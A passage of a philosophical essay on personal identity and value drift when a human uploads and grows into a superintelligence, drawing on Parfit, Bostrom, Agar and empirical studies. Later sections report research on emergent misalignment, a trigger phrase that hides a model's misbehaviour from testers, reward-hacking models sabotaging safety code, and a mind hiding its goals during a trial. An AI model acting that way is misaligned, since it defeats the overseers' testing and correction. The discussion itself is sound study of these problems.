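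The merger lasts only while its two parts are roughly matched in ability. If the AI becomes a thousand times more capable and Joan's brain stays as it is, she goes back to being served, with less privacy than Bertie, who could keep his thoughts from Jeeves. For her own thinking to keep up, her brain has to change too, and beyond some point neurons will be too slow. The last stage of Buterin's plan is uploading, so anyone who follows it to the end will have chosen to become superintelligent themselves.

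## Whether an enhanced upload is still the same person

To become superintelligent by uploading, Joan would have to survive two changes. Her mind would have to move from a brain to a computer, and then grow until it was as far above her present mind as hers is above a mouse's. Philosophers have argued much more about the move than about the growth. Yet a perfect upload would have the same memories and concerns that Joan had the day before, while the superintelligence it grew into might have very little in common with her.

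### Why the move is in dispute

Chalmers gives an argument on each side. If a scan leaves Joan unharmed, the upload must be somebody else. Killing her during the scan would change nothing in the computer, so it is hard to see how her death could make the upload her. But suppose technicians replace 1% of her brain each month with circuits that do the same job. She doesn't seem to die in any particular month, and after 100 months she is an upload. Chalmers writes that he would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative were an ever slower life in a biological brain.

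Schneider uses similar stories to reach darker conclusions. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*, discusses a novel in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer him into an android. After the scan he is still lying in the machine with his tumour, and the android leaves to live his life. Schneider argues against patternism, the theory that a person is the pattern of information processing in her brain. Jake and the android have the same pattern but are two people, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Patternists could add that a person must also follow an unbroken path through space and time, but then nobody could survive by uploading.

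Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, also imagines a patient whose doctor replaces 1% of her neurons at each visit. By the end the patient consists of new matter, just as a copy would, yet no single visit could have killed her. Chalmers takes this to suggest that she survives. Schneider thinks it shows a problem with patternism, because patternists cannot say at which visit a copy replaced her.

Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that the most dramatic ways of enhancing our minds could kill us. He treats uploading as a bet in which the uploader gains some abilities if computers can be conscious. If they can't, she dies and loses the long and healthy life she could have had in her own body. Joan would be betting even more, since a superintelligence is offering to look after her body for as long as she likes.

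Suppose she makes the bet and wins. She is now running on a computer, conscious and still herself, but no cleverer than before. How much cleverer can she become without turning into someone else?

### Bodies, memories and life stories

Animalists think that a person is a living organism and lasts exactly as long as the organism does, so no upload could be Joan. But they can accept that Joan would survive becoming more intelligent. Her organism was once an embryo that could not think, and it could equally well become a genius. If new neurons made her living brain superintelligent overnight, the organism would survive and so would Joan, even if she stopped caring about everything she had cared about before.

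Turner and Schneider describe a related view in *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), on which a person is the material of her brain and body. They imagine a product called Merge, which moves a customer's mental functions to remote computers over five years, and conclude that on this view the customer would cease to exist. But defenders of the view must allow some replacement of material. Schneider quotes Kurzweil's remark that even neurons change all their molecules within a month, and people survive that.

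Most people who hope to upload prefer a psychological theory, which says that Joan survives if the right mental links survive. The simplest version requires memory, and Thomas Reid found a flaw in that version in 1785. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general, who remembers capturing the flag but not the flogging. If memory determined identity, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

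Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) avoids this problem by treating psychological continuity as a chain of strong connections. Parfit calls a person at two times strongly connected if at least half as many direct psychological links hold between them as normally hold from one day to the next. Only neighbouring stages of the chain need to be strongly connected, so the general can be the same person as the boy. By this test, Joan would not survive becoming superintelligent overnight if only 5% of the usual links remained in the morning. She would pass if she kept more than half of them at every stage, even if hardly any linked the first stage directly to the last.

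The answer is less clear if she gains abilities and forgets nothing. Schneider asks whether a memory chip for a law student, or a new sense such as echolocation, would break the person's pattern. She thinks that erasing someone's childhood memories clearly would and that repairing ageing cells clearly would not. But becoming superintelligent may involve changes that fall between these two cases.

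Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, gives a reason to doubt that additions are as harmless as they seem when we simply count links. Danaher explains it in an essay for IEET. The brain stores outlines of the past, not a video recording, and fills them in using present knowledge and concerns. In his last years Ronald Reagan is said to have forgotten that he had been president. Agar suggests that the outlines may have survived, but that Alzheimer's disease had destroyed the knowledge Reagan needed to fill them in.

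Enhancement might cut people off from their memories in another way, by making their old lives seem trivial. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, which meant a good deal to him, but a radically enhanced Danaher might not think it worth remembering. Agar's own example is Anaplian, a woman in Banks's novel *Matter*, who becomes far stronger and faster and gradually cares less about who she used to be. The example is weak evidence because she also had good reasons to dislike the backward and patriarchal society she came from.

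Agar claims only that enhancement might do this to us, and that we would be wise not to risk it. But a superintelligent mind would have plenty of room to remember a bike ride. If Joan stopped recalling her old life after being enhanced, it would probably be because she no longer cared about it, so the danger would lie more in the change to her values than in her greater intelligence.

Turner and Schneider explain that narrative theorists such as the philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd require more than links: a person must also join her experiences into a story of her own life. Joan's human years might take up little of that story. If she ran a thousand times faster than a brain, she would live through 1,000 years of thought in one calendar year, and her first 52 years would then make up less than 5% of her life. She might still survive, since a soldier can build his whole life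 story around one week. But she has to tell the story herself. Turner and Schneider worry that devices which record people's lives and arrange them into stories could turn autobiography into biography. If the servant that designed Joan's enhancement also wrote the part explaining how a surveyor became a superintelligence, she might not be the author of her own story.

### If identity is not what matters

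Parfit thought that all these theorists were wrong to focus on identity. Suppose surgeons put each half of Joan's brain into a new body, and each half can support all her memories and her whole character. Two women wake up, each convinced that she is Joan. Joan can't be both of them, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be her. So strictly speaking, she no longer exists. But if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that Joan had survived, and Parfit argued that a double success can't be as bad as death. He concluded that we have reason to care about psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them, and that identity matters only because it usually comes with them.

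Schneider compares knowingly giving up an essential part of oneself to suicide. Parfit's view somewhat weakens this charge, because he thinks the loss can be a matter of degree. But the loss can still be large. If Joan has few links to the superintelligence that grows out of her, she has less reason to look forward to its life.

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), the philosopher Jeff McMahan suggests a way to estimate how much less. He describes time-relative interests, which reflect what a person has reason to care about now for her own sake. The strength of such an interest depends on how good the future benefit is and how closely she is connected to the person who will enjoy it. McMahan asks readers to imagine being 20, with a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would give them a long and happy life, but erase their memories and leave them with a very different character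 and different values. He expects most people to doubt that they should take it.

Suppose that the life of a superintelligence would be ten times as good as Joan's life under the servant's care, but that her connection to it would be only 5% as strong as her connection to herself if she stayed as she is. Staying counts as 1. Growing counts as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so she should stay. At 10% the two come out equal, because 10 × 0.1 = 1, and above that she should grow. (McMahan himself would not apply the sum to an upload, because he thinks a person lasts only as long as enough of her brain can support consciousness.)

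The figure for staying may be too high if Joan expects to live for centuries. The philosopher Walter Glannon argued that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because its later parts would lose their links to the earlier ones. Bostrom replies that people can have projects lasting for centuries, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would preserve the remaining links. Still, some links would probably fade. If Joan's connection to her long human life averaged 50%, staying would count as only 0.5, and growth would break even at 5% instead of 10%.

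A bigger problem is that it isn't obvious what the percentage measures. A mind could keep all of Joan's memories and traits but have a thousand times as many in total. All of Joan is still there, which suggests a connection of 100% and a value of 10. But only 0.1% of the mind came from her, which suggests a value of 0.01. Ordinary cases support counting how much of Joan is left, since we don't think that learning trigonometry made her less connected to her younger self. But if the old memories don't affect what the mind does, keeping them seems more like archiving Joan than keeping her alive.

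Bernard Williams's paper *The Self and the Future* (1970) raises another doubt. Williams imagines that someone is going to torture him tomorrow, after replacing his memories with someone else's. Knowing that his memories will be replaced doesn't make him any less afraid. If Joan learned that the superintelligence would spend its life in agony, she would probably feel more than a twentieth of the usual dread. Perhaps a twentieth is all she ought to feel, but if it isn't, she shouldn't apply that discount to the superintelligence's joys either.

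### Gods, babies and children

The worry that enhancement might replace a person is much older than computers. Aristotle thought that you can't wish for a friend's own sake that he become a god, because your friend would no longer be there to benefit. Walker (2008) explains in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* that this matters to anyone who claims a right to enhance herself, because her right over her own body and mind ends when she ceases to exist. If the enhancement replaces her, she has consented only to her own death and the use of her remains to make a new person, who has not consented.

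Walker first replies that people can survive without remaining members of their species. He imagines kind scientists from Mars replacing his diseased legs, then his organs and finally his neurons with artificial parts, until nothing biological is left. His friends notice no difference. He also suspects that becoming a god sounds fatal partly because we picture it happening in an instant. He thinks we would find it easier to recognise a friend who had grown a little wiser every day for decades.

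But he doesn't rule out sudden change. He imagines a people whose babies look like ours until they are two days old, then turn overnight into adults who already know the language and culture. It would be odd to tell these people that all their babies die on the second night. However, a two-day-old baby has no plans and hardly any memories to lose, so a closer comparison would be a people who lived ordinary lives until they were 52 and then turned overnight into something their families couldn't understand. Those families might well mourn them as dead.

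Bostrom gives a more careful answer in the form of seven conditions. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if all of them hold:

- (a) the changes add new capacities or improve old ones, and sacrifice none
- (b) they happen gradually over a long period
- (c) the person freely and competently chooses each step
- (d) she can still use her old capacities from time to time
- (e) she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions
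- (f) she keeps many of her relationships and social ties
- (g) the change fits the story of her life and her idea of herself

This is a sensible list, partly because it doesn't depend on one theory. Condition (e) should satisfy psychological theorists, and (g) narrative theorists. But some of the conditions become much harder to meet as the mind grows. A superintelligent Joan could still play chess at her old level, as (d) requires, if she deliberately ignored nearly everything she saw on the board, but that would be more like imitating the old Joan than being her. Condition (f) requires her to stay close to her brother. If she ran a thousand times faster than he did, each of his sentences would seem to her to take hours.

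Bostrom doesn't think every condition has to hold. He also says we shouldn't apply a stricter standard to enhancement than to emigrating, changing careers or converting to a religion. Bostrom reports that DeGrazia, in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (2005), finds most objections based on identity unsuccessful, though mainly for milder enhancements. An emigrant who changes her religion still has a human mind, and her old friends can understand what she tells them about the change.

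Bostrom mainly compares enhancement to growing up. Joan has changed enormously since she was a baby. He argues that if our standard of identity is loose enough to count her as the same person, it should also allow other changes no deeper than that one, including some that would make her posthuman. If our standard is so strict that she is no longer the same person, he argues, losing one's identity in this sense is nothing to fear, because nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up.

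This is a good reply to anyone who treats every deep change as a kind of death. But we may approve of growing up because no adult disappears in the process. A baby has few links to itself a year from now whether or not it develops, so it loses very little connection by developing. Joan has strong links to herself a year from now if she stays as she is, and she would lose many of them by growing fast. An older child is a better precedent, since a ten-year-old has friends, plans and a den in the woods, and will lose interest in most of them. Still, the child has no good alternative, because staying ten while all one's friends grow up would be a sad life, whereas Joan can stay human among other humans for as long as she likes.

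Agar has a different explanation of why the comparison fails. *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) explains that he defines adulthood as the stage at which a being can make final plans for its own life. Childhood is preparation for that stage, so a child's plans lack authority. If Joan intends to become posthuman, she makes herself a child again, because all her plans then depend on the approval of someone she hasn't yet become. If each enhanced mind wants a further enhancement, none of them ever reaches adulthood.

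Danaher, who wrote the post, objects that this definition nearly settles the argument in advance, and that it isn't clear why one stage of life should have authority over another. Agar also complains that we have no posthuman parents to guide us. Danaher answers that we will have some as soon as the first people make the change. The superintelligence could guide Joan even sooner, although it has never been a child itself.

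Agar (2014) argues in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* that parents are right to stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, which the adult might regret, because most children want to become adults. But someone who doesn't plan to become posthuman can ignore what a posthuman would think of her marriage or her love of Jane Austen. Agar sees nothing objectively inferior about being a chimpanzee, but thinks becoming one would be a mistake for him, given what he cares about, and he thinks the same about becoming posthuman. This supports Joan's choice if she wants to stay as she is, but doesn't show that she would be wrong to want to grow.

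Agar also agrees that someone might reasonably risk her identity to avoid death, as a driver might jump from a car heading for a cliff. Bostrom's reply to Glannon likewise compares developing with dying. That comparison would have been right for most people in history, but the superintelligence has removed the threat of death for Joan, so she needs a different reason to risk her identity.

### How most people judge

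Philosophers' examples depend heavily on readers' intuitions, so it helps to know what those intuitions are. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. Participants rated their agreement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if his mind was unchanged, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 if he lost his moral conscience.

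In another study, 209 people considered pills that would each permanently remove one trait. On average, they thought losing a moral trait would change a person by 61%, losing a memory by 39%, and losing a perceptual ability by 38%. A third group of 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years apart. They said that becoming cruel would change his true self by 71%, getting better at planning ahead by 39%, and knowing more words by 34%.

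FORRT's *The essential moral self* records a successful replication in 2025. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You?* describes a study that found the same pattern with real people, by asking those who knew dementia patients how the patients seemed to them. Moral decline made patients seem like different people, while amnesia had no measurable effect.

By this standard, Joan could become much cleverer and still be Joan, as long as she stayed kind. Keeping her memories would not be enough. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar discusses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which the aliens' victims keep all their memories but acquire the aliens' values. A strict memory theorist would have to say that the victims survive, but most audiences would disagree. However, nobody in these experiments had to judge anything like a superintelligence, and being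 better at planning ahead is a very small step towards becoming one. Some moral improvements would also seem to change a person, since the participants thought that becoming generous would alter the friend by 61%.

The direction of a change matters too. In 2015 Kevin Tobia told people about a man, Phineas, who survives an iron spike through the head. In one version a kind man becomes cruel, and in the other a cruel man becomes kind. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether they agreed more with someone who thinks Phineas is still the same person or with someone who thinks he isn't. The change was equally large in both versions, but people were more inclined to say that Phineas was still the same person if he had improved, according to *One—But Not the Same*.

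Tobia suspected that a similar effect makes some of Parfit's own examples persuasive. In one, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals fears that he will abandon them when he inherits his estates. The change seems to destroy the young man, perhaps partly because readers think he gets worse. LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* describes how Tobia tested this with a version in which the nobleman starts out opposed to socialism.

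If approval affects judgements of identity, we should be careful about comparing enhancement to growing up. We think of growing up as an improvement, which may be part of why we feel so sure the child survives it. People will likewise tend to think they would survive enhancement if they expect it to be wonderful, and that they wouldn't if they find it creepy.

*One—But Not the Same* also reports a criticism of the whole line of research, which is that participants may have confused being the same person with being similar. People who say that a friend hasn't been the same person since his divorce mean that he has changed, not that he has ceased to exist. The experiments may therefore be better evidence of whether Joan's brother would feel that he still had his sister than of whether she would still exist. An animalist would see this as more of a defect than Parfit would.

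### Which enhancements would replace Joan

The table applies the theories to four possible futures. In the first column, Joan never uploads. In the others, we drop the assumption that an upload is Joan so that we can include the animalist view.

| Theory | Superintelligent in her living body, with most memories and traits suddenly lost | Exact upload, no cleverer | Superintelligent upload that keeps most memories and traits | Superintelligent upload that suddenly loses most of them |
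|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalism | Survives | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced |
| Psychological continuity | Replaced | Survives, if any cause will do and there is no rival copy | Survives on the same terms | Replaced |
| Narrative identity | Replaced, unless she can still make the old life part of her story | Survives on the same terms, if she continues the story | Survives on the same terms, if the story is still hers | Replaced, with the same exception |
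| Parfit | Most of what matters is lost | What matters is kept | Most of what matters is kept | Most of what matters is lost |

None of these theories implies that greater intelligence alone would make Joan a different person. An animalist would see the danger in moving to a computer, while everyone else would see it in losing the memories, character and concerns that Joan has now. Someone unsure which theory is right could reduce the risk by staying in a living brain and keeping as much of herself as possible, but she would probably never catch up with the machines. The best case for the upload is the third column, which assumes that Joan's old traits still shape what the greater mind does.

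Asking that mind whether it is still Joan wouldn't settle the matter because, as Turner and Schneider point out, a survivor and a mere copy would both remember being her and say yes. They think tests might one day show whether a chip can support consciousness, but they can't see how anyone could test a theory of identity. They therefore recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the dispute, much as doctors explain a drug's risks. But doctors learn those risks by following up earlier patients, and following up earlier customers wouldn't show how many of them had survived.

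## Whether a person's values can survive the enhancement

Even if the enhanced mind is still Joan, it may not want what she hoped it would. On most theories of identity, a kind man who turns cruel after a head injury is still the same man, but his family has to deal with his cruelty. A change in values is easier to test for than a change in identity, because other people can see whether the enhanced Joan visits her brother and cares how he is.

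### Changing one part of a brain

In *Growing Up is Hard* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that evolution adapted each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are now. Strengthening the signals from Joan's frontal cortex could change what she notices and what she wants, because they compete with signals from the rest of her brain. Enlarging her frontal cortex therefore might not simply make her cleverer, even though it grew a great deal as humans evolved from apes.

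His example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome struggle with simple shape puzzles, but they often speak fluently and are so sociable that they lack the normal fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation is that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual while the front is spared, so signals from the front dominate. Practice might explain the fluent speech instead, since talking is what these children do best, but it doesn't easily explain the missing fear. If Deacon is right, a change in the relative size of two brain regions can alter whom a person trusts.

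Small chemical changes may also cause psychosis, and a brain that tolerates one alteration may not tolerate five. Yudkowsky worries most about changes that don't look like illness. Joan's goals might shift slightly with each upgrade, as her emotions settled into a new balance, and she might never notice.

Some upgrades should disturb Joan less. Running an upload faster speeds up all its parts equally, though even this might affect how she learns, since brains learn partly by linking events that happen close together. Bostrom and Ord's point about the limits on brain evolution suggests that Joan could become cleverer, but it doesn't show that her goals would stay the same.

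Yudkowsky's *Changing Emotions* (2009) is about changing one's own emotions. His main example is a man who wants a woman's brain for a week. One commenter, a trans woman, objected that the essay assumes too readily that gendered behaviour is fixed in the brain at birth. This objection doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's point about memory. A memory is a pattern laid down for particular circuits, so someone who replaces the circuits may remember what she did without being able to feel why she did it. To understand her own past, the new mind might have to keep the old circuits running alongside the new ones. Yudkowsky also warns that after the wrong emotional change, "you won't want to change back."

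Joan would at least have expert help. Yudkowsky thinks a well-designed AI could upgrade one part of a brain while adjusting everything that depends on it, whereas people working by trial and error might go mad before they succeeded. But her superintelligence would also need to know which of her attitudes to preserve, and some of them may be mistakes that she would be glad to lose.

### Damage, discovery and reflection

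Suppose an upgrade to Joan's memory also weakens the distress she feels when someone else is hurt. She now cares less about other people, although she has learned nothing that gives her a reason to. The upgrade has damaged her values, and this is the clearest case of value drift.

Her values might also change if she learns that the world doesn't contain quite the things she valued. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is a mind's list of the things that exist and the states they can be in. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include the kind of atoms its goal was defined by, and it has to work out what it now wants.

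De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old ontology into the new one. If U gives the value of each state in the old ontology, and φ matches each state in the new ontology to states in the old one, then applying φ and then U gives the value of each new state. Finding φ is the difficult part, and de Blanc looks for the match that makes the two ontologies' predictions agree as closely as possible, including their predictions of what the agent will see.

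He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four locations, then discovers that it has five. It can tell when it is at either end, but the locations between look alike. The program matched each end in the new model to the same end in the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The program split the new middle location almost evenly between the two old inner ones, 0.503 to 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, the translation would have unintentionally counted the middle as about half a success.

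Surveyors face a mild version of this problem. Continents drift by a few centimetres a year, so a boundary can't be both a fixed set of coordinates and a fixed line between two gardens. Most people, once told, say they meant the line between the gardens. Joan might find it harder to say what she meant by wanting her brother to be happy if a greater mind discovered that "happy" covers six different conditions and he can't have them all. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computing for a large ontology.

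Reflection is the third source of change, and the one people welcome. Joan may realise that she has looked down on her sister-in-law for years out of envy, and stop because she can't defend that attitude. She has changed by thinking about it, though nobody has damaged her and she may have learned nothing new about her sister-in-law.

Joan can't tell these cases apart by asking herself afterwards whether she is glad she changed, because she will tend to approve of whatever values she then has. A better test is whether the earlier Joan would have changed her mind in the same way if she had been given the same facts and arguments but her feelings had not been altered. She would probably have given up the envy but not the sympathy. The test can't be used when no human brain can follow the facts and arguments, as with the discoveries for which she wanted a greater mind.

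### Why a mind guards its goals

An enhanced Joan might protect her values herself. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will try to protect its own values. A mind that wants something will usually get less of it if its future self wants something else. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If someone gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it now cares about, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change.

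Omohundro allows three exceptions. A mind might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to have none. It might save storage space by deleting goals it never expects to use. Or it might deter an enemy by making itself value revenge and letting the enemy see the change. His later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that a desperate system may agree to change its goals in exchange for money or survival. These deals matter little to Joan, who has enough to live on and no enemies.

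The argument applies less well to people than to machines given a definite goal. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to write their goals down clearly before changing themselves, so that later versions can preserve them. Joan couldn't easily do this. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things have many partly separate ways of telling good from bad, which evolved at different times and respond to different situations, and that no single formula can capture them. If that is right, a written list of Joan's values would leave out much of what moves her, and a mind that preserved the list could still lose the rest.

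Guarding every value would also be a mistake. A slave owner in 1750 who had learned to lock his values in place would have kept his views on slavery for life. Joan needs a way to protect her values from damage while still being able to revise them through discovery and reflection. Omohundro's argument gives her a motive to look for one, but no way to decide which changes to resist.

### Trusting a smarter successor

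Suppose Joan does know what she wants to preserve, and has to decide whether to switch on a cleverer version of herself. She can't work out everything that version will do, or she would already be as clever as it is. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more general form of this difficulty. In traditional theories of rational action, the agent stands outside the world and has a complete model of it, whereas a real agent is part of the world and has to reason about itself too, using a model small enough to fit inside the agent.

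She could try to show in general terms that the successor will act well, without predicting each act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this for minds that rely on formal proof, and found an obstacle in a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let T be the rules of proof that a mind uses, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem applies to any T that can handle basic arithmetic:

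**If T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.**

A parent might require proof that a successor's actions will be safe before building it. If the successor uses the same rules, T, and acts only when it has proved an action safe, the parent must establish that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. This has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "this action is safe" and □φ means that T proves φ. By Löb's theorem, the parent can establish this only for actions it could already prove safe. If it could do so for every statement, T would prove everything, including falsehoods. The parent can approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor's own successor would need still weaker rules, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

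People don't reason by formal proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to minds that reason with probabilities. They say one agent trusts another if it would not choose to modify it. They sketch proofs that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves, but admit the results are unsatisfying. In one, the agent chooses all its future actions at once, so it never has to trust a later self that reconsiders them. The other depends on the agent believing its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

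If Joan reasons with probabilities, she can accept a small risk at each step, but the risks add up. If she goes through a thousand upgrades, each with a one in a thousand chance of corrupting her values, she has about a 37% chance of keeping them intact. For a 99% chance, the risk at each step would have to be about one in 100,000. She could improve her odds by choosing only upgrades that are easy to check, and later versions of her could repair many mistakes, though a version whose values had changed might not recognize the change as a mistake.

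### Drugs that change what people want

Doctors already prescribe drugs that sometimes change what patients want. Joan's brother may have taken one before his cure. People with Parkinson's disease have too little dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and in motivation and reward. Drugs called dopamine agonists mimic its effects.

In the largest study across many clinics, researchers interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada about gambling, sexual behaviour, buying and binge eating. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that the researchers chose patients at random from those coming in for scheduled visits, and that a manufacturer supported the work. According to MDedge's account of results presented by the neurologist and psychiatrist Daniel Weintraub and his colleagues, 17% of patients taking dopamine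 agonists had at least one of the four disorders, compared with 7% of other patients. The figures were 7.2% and 2.9% for compulsive buying, and 3.5% and 1.6% for gambling.

A study that looks at patients only once can't show that the drugs caused the difference, but other evidence suggests they did. In Spain, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* compared 613 patients with 179 people without the disease. Impulse control disorders affected 12.7% of the patients and 1.6% of the others, and the patients' risk rose with their dose of dopamine agonist. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found that most such behaviours were more common in people taking these drugs than in people who had stopped. According to *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, lowering the dose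 usually helps.

It is less clear whether patients notice the change. A review, *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, reports that many don't regard their behaviour as a problem, and that some hide it out of shame. But *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* found no systematic difference between patients' and caregivers' reports, and where the two differed slightly, patients tended to report more trouble. These patients might be unusually frank, since people hiding a gambling habit may not volunteer for a study that also questions their caregivers.

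A man who is ashamed of gambling away his savings still judges himself by his old values, so the drug has changed his impulses more than his values. If he no longer sees anything wrong with it, his case is closer to what Joan has to fear.

An upload that reproduced the dopamine system in working detail would probably be vulnerable to the same kind of disturbance. Engineers could alter that system far more drastically than any pill does, but they could also correct it more precisely. These drugs, however, act directly on a system involved in reward, and about five in six patients who took them had none of the four disorders. The studies therefore don't show that an upgrade to Joan's spatial reasoning would make her a gambler, but they do show that a treatment can do what doctors intended and also change what a patient wants. Patients can usually recover because a doctor or relative whose brain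 the drug hasn't affected can ask for a lower dose.

### Language models trained on a narrow task

Language models give a more dramatic example. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. When the researchers then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising the idea of AI enslaving people or offering dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions.

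When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code for a computer security class, the same code did not have this effect. So the code alone wasn't responsible. The training apparently taught the model about the sort of character who would slip flaws into a stranger's program, and the model behaved like that character in other situations.

Later researchers have found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research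 code in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the other misbehavior.

These percentages don't carry over to an upload. A language model learns its whole character from text, and further training can adjust weights throughout the network, whereas Joan has lived experience and her engineers could work on one region at a time. The models had also been trained to do something harmful, which was to write flawed code, and a control group trained on secure code didn't change. Nobody plans to train Joan that way, so the experiments give little reason to think that better memory alone would corrupt her.

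The comparison is closer for habits Joan might pick up after the enhancement. Suppose she finds that the quickest way to get through a meeting with ordinary people is to steer them without their noticing. If she does this often enough, she may come to think of herself as someone who manipulates people, and start manipulating her brother too. This could happen even if the engineers made no mistakes. It is uncertain whether human minds generalise in this way as readily as language models do, but it would be strange not to monitor for it.

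### Saved versions

An upload is easier to protect than a living brain because it can be copied. Joan could save a copy of herself before each upgrade and go back to it if something went wrong. This would work well against obvious damage. If she woke up terrified of doors, for example, the superintelligence could restore her and try a different upgrade.

A saved version is no use if nobody wants to restore it. If the upgrade has weakened Joan's sympathy, she may feel calmer and more efficient, and see no reason to go back. So somebody else has to be able to order the restoration, under rules she agreed to beforehand. Even then, later saved versions will include any shift too small for anyone to notice, so she would need to keep the original as well as the latest.

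Restoring her also means deleting or pausing the changed mind, which Yudkowsky describes as "being murdered or suspended to disk". Murder seems the wrong word if she loses only an afternoon, since people lose hours of memory to anaesthetics and drink. But if she runs a thousand times faster than a brain, restoring last month's version would erase more than 80 years of experience. Pausing the changed mind instead of deleting it would avoid killing anyone, but would leave someone in storage with a reasonable claim to be woken.

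### Trial copies

Joan could instead upgrade a copy of herself first and watch what happened. Others could question the copy about her brother, put it under stress and compare its choices with hers. That should expose most changes that show up quickly.

A trial on a copy of Joan would miss changes in her values that take years to develop or appear only in particular circumstances. Betley and colleagues trained one model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase was present. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase appeared and seemed normal otherwise, so anyone testing it without the phrase would have passed it. The copy would also know that it was on trial. If it had come to want something Joan would reject, it would have Omohundro's reason to hide this until the trial was over.

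Running more copies helps less than it might seem. If each of 100 copies had an independent 3% chance of going wrong, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures. Copies of the same woman with the same upgrade are also not independent, so they may all share a fault that takes ten years to appear.

Running many copies and keeping the best carries a further danger. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala describes how the biologist Sol Spiegelman let viral RNA copy itself in dishes where copying was all it needed to do. The fastest-copying strands took over, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. If Joan repeatedly chose whichever copy reasoned best, her fondness for her brother would be no better protected than the discarded RNA. Sotala is writing about competition between minds, which the superintelligence could prevent, but a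 badly chosen test could have the same effect without any competitors.

If the copies are conscious, each is also someone with Joan's memories, who may go mad or suffer in her place. Joan's consent beforehand doesn't settle what she owes them, because a copy that wakes up in pain may reasonably withdraw it. Copies that turn out well may not want to stop existing. She should therefore run few of them, and decide before she begins how they will live afterwards.

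### Review by the unenhanced Joan

One copy could stay as Joan is now and judge each stage against what she originally cared about. This would catch a gradual change in values that every recent version had accepted. Sotala describes a man who has a bad day and makes himself permanently a little happier. Permanent bliss then seems less bad to him, so he changes himself a little more. Each version might approve of the next, but the man who had the bad day would be appalled at the last. If Joan lost 1% of her remaining original concerns at each of 200 steps, she would keep about 13% of them.

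But the reviewer might reject good changes along with bad ones. If the greater mind has discovered that happiness is really six things, its new priorities may look to her like indifference. It could try to explain, but she might not follow, and a mind that much cleverer could probably persuade her of something false. Her veto would be most reliable early on, while she could still check the reasons for a change.

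She would also have a strange life and would never be enhanced herself. If she kept running, her new experiences would gradually make her someone other than the Joan who made the rules. If others paused her between reviews, she would wake every few years among people who had moved on, give an opinion and be paused again.

### Resetting the copies

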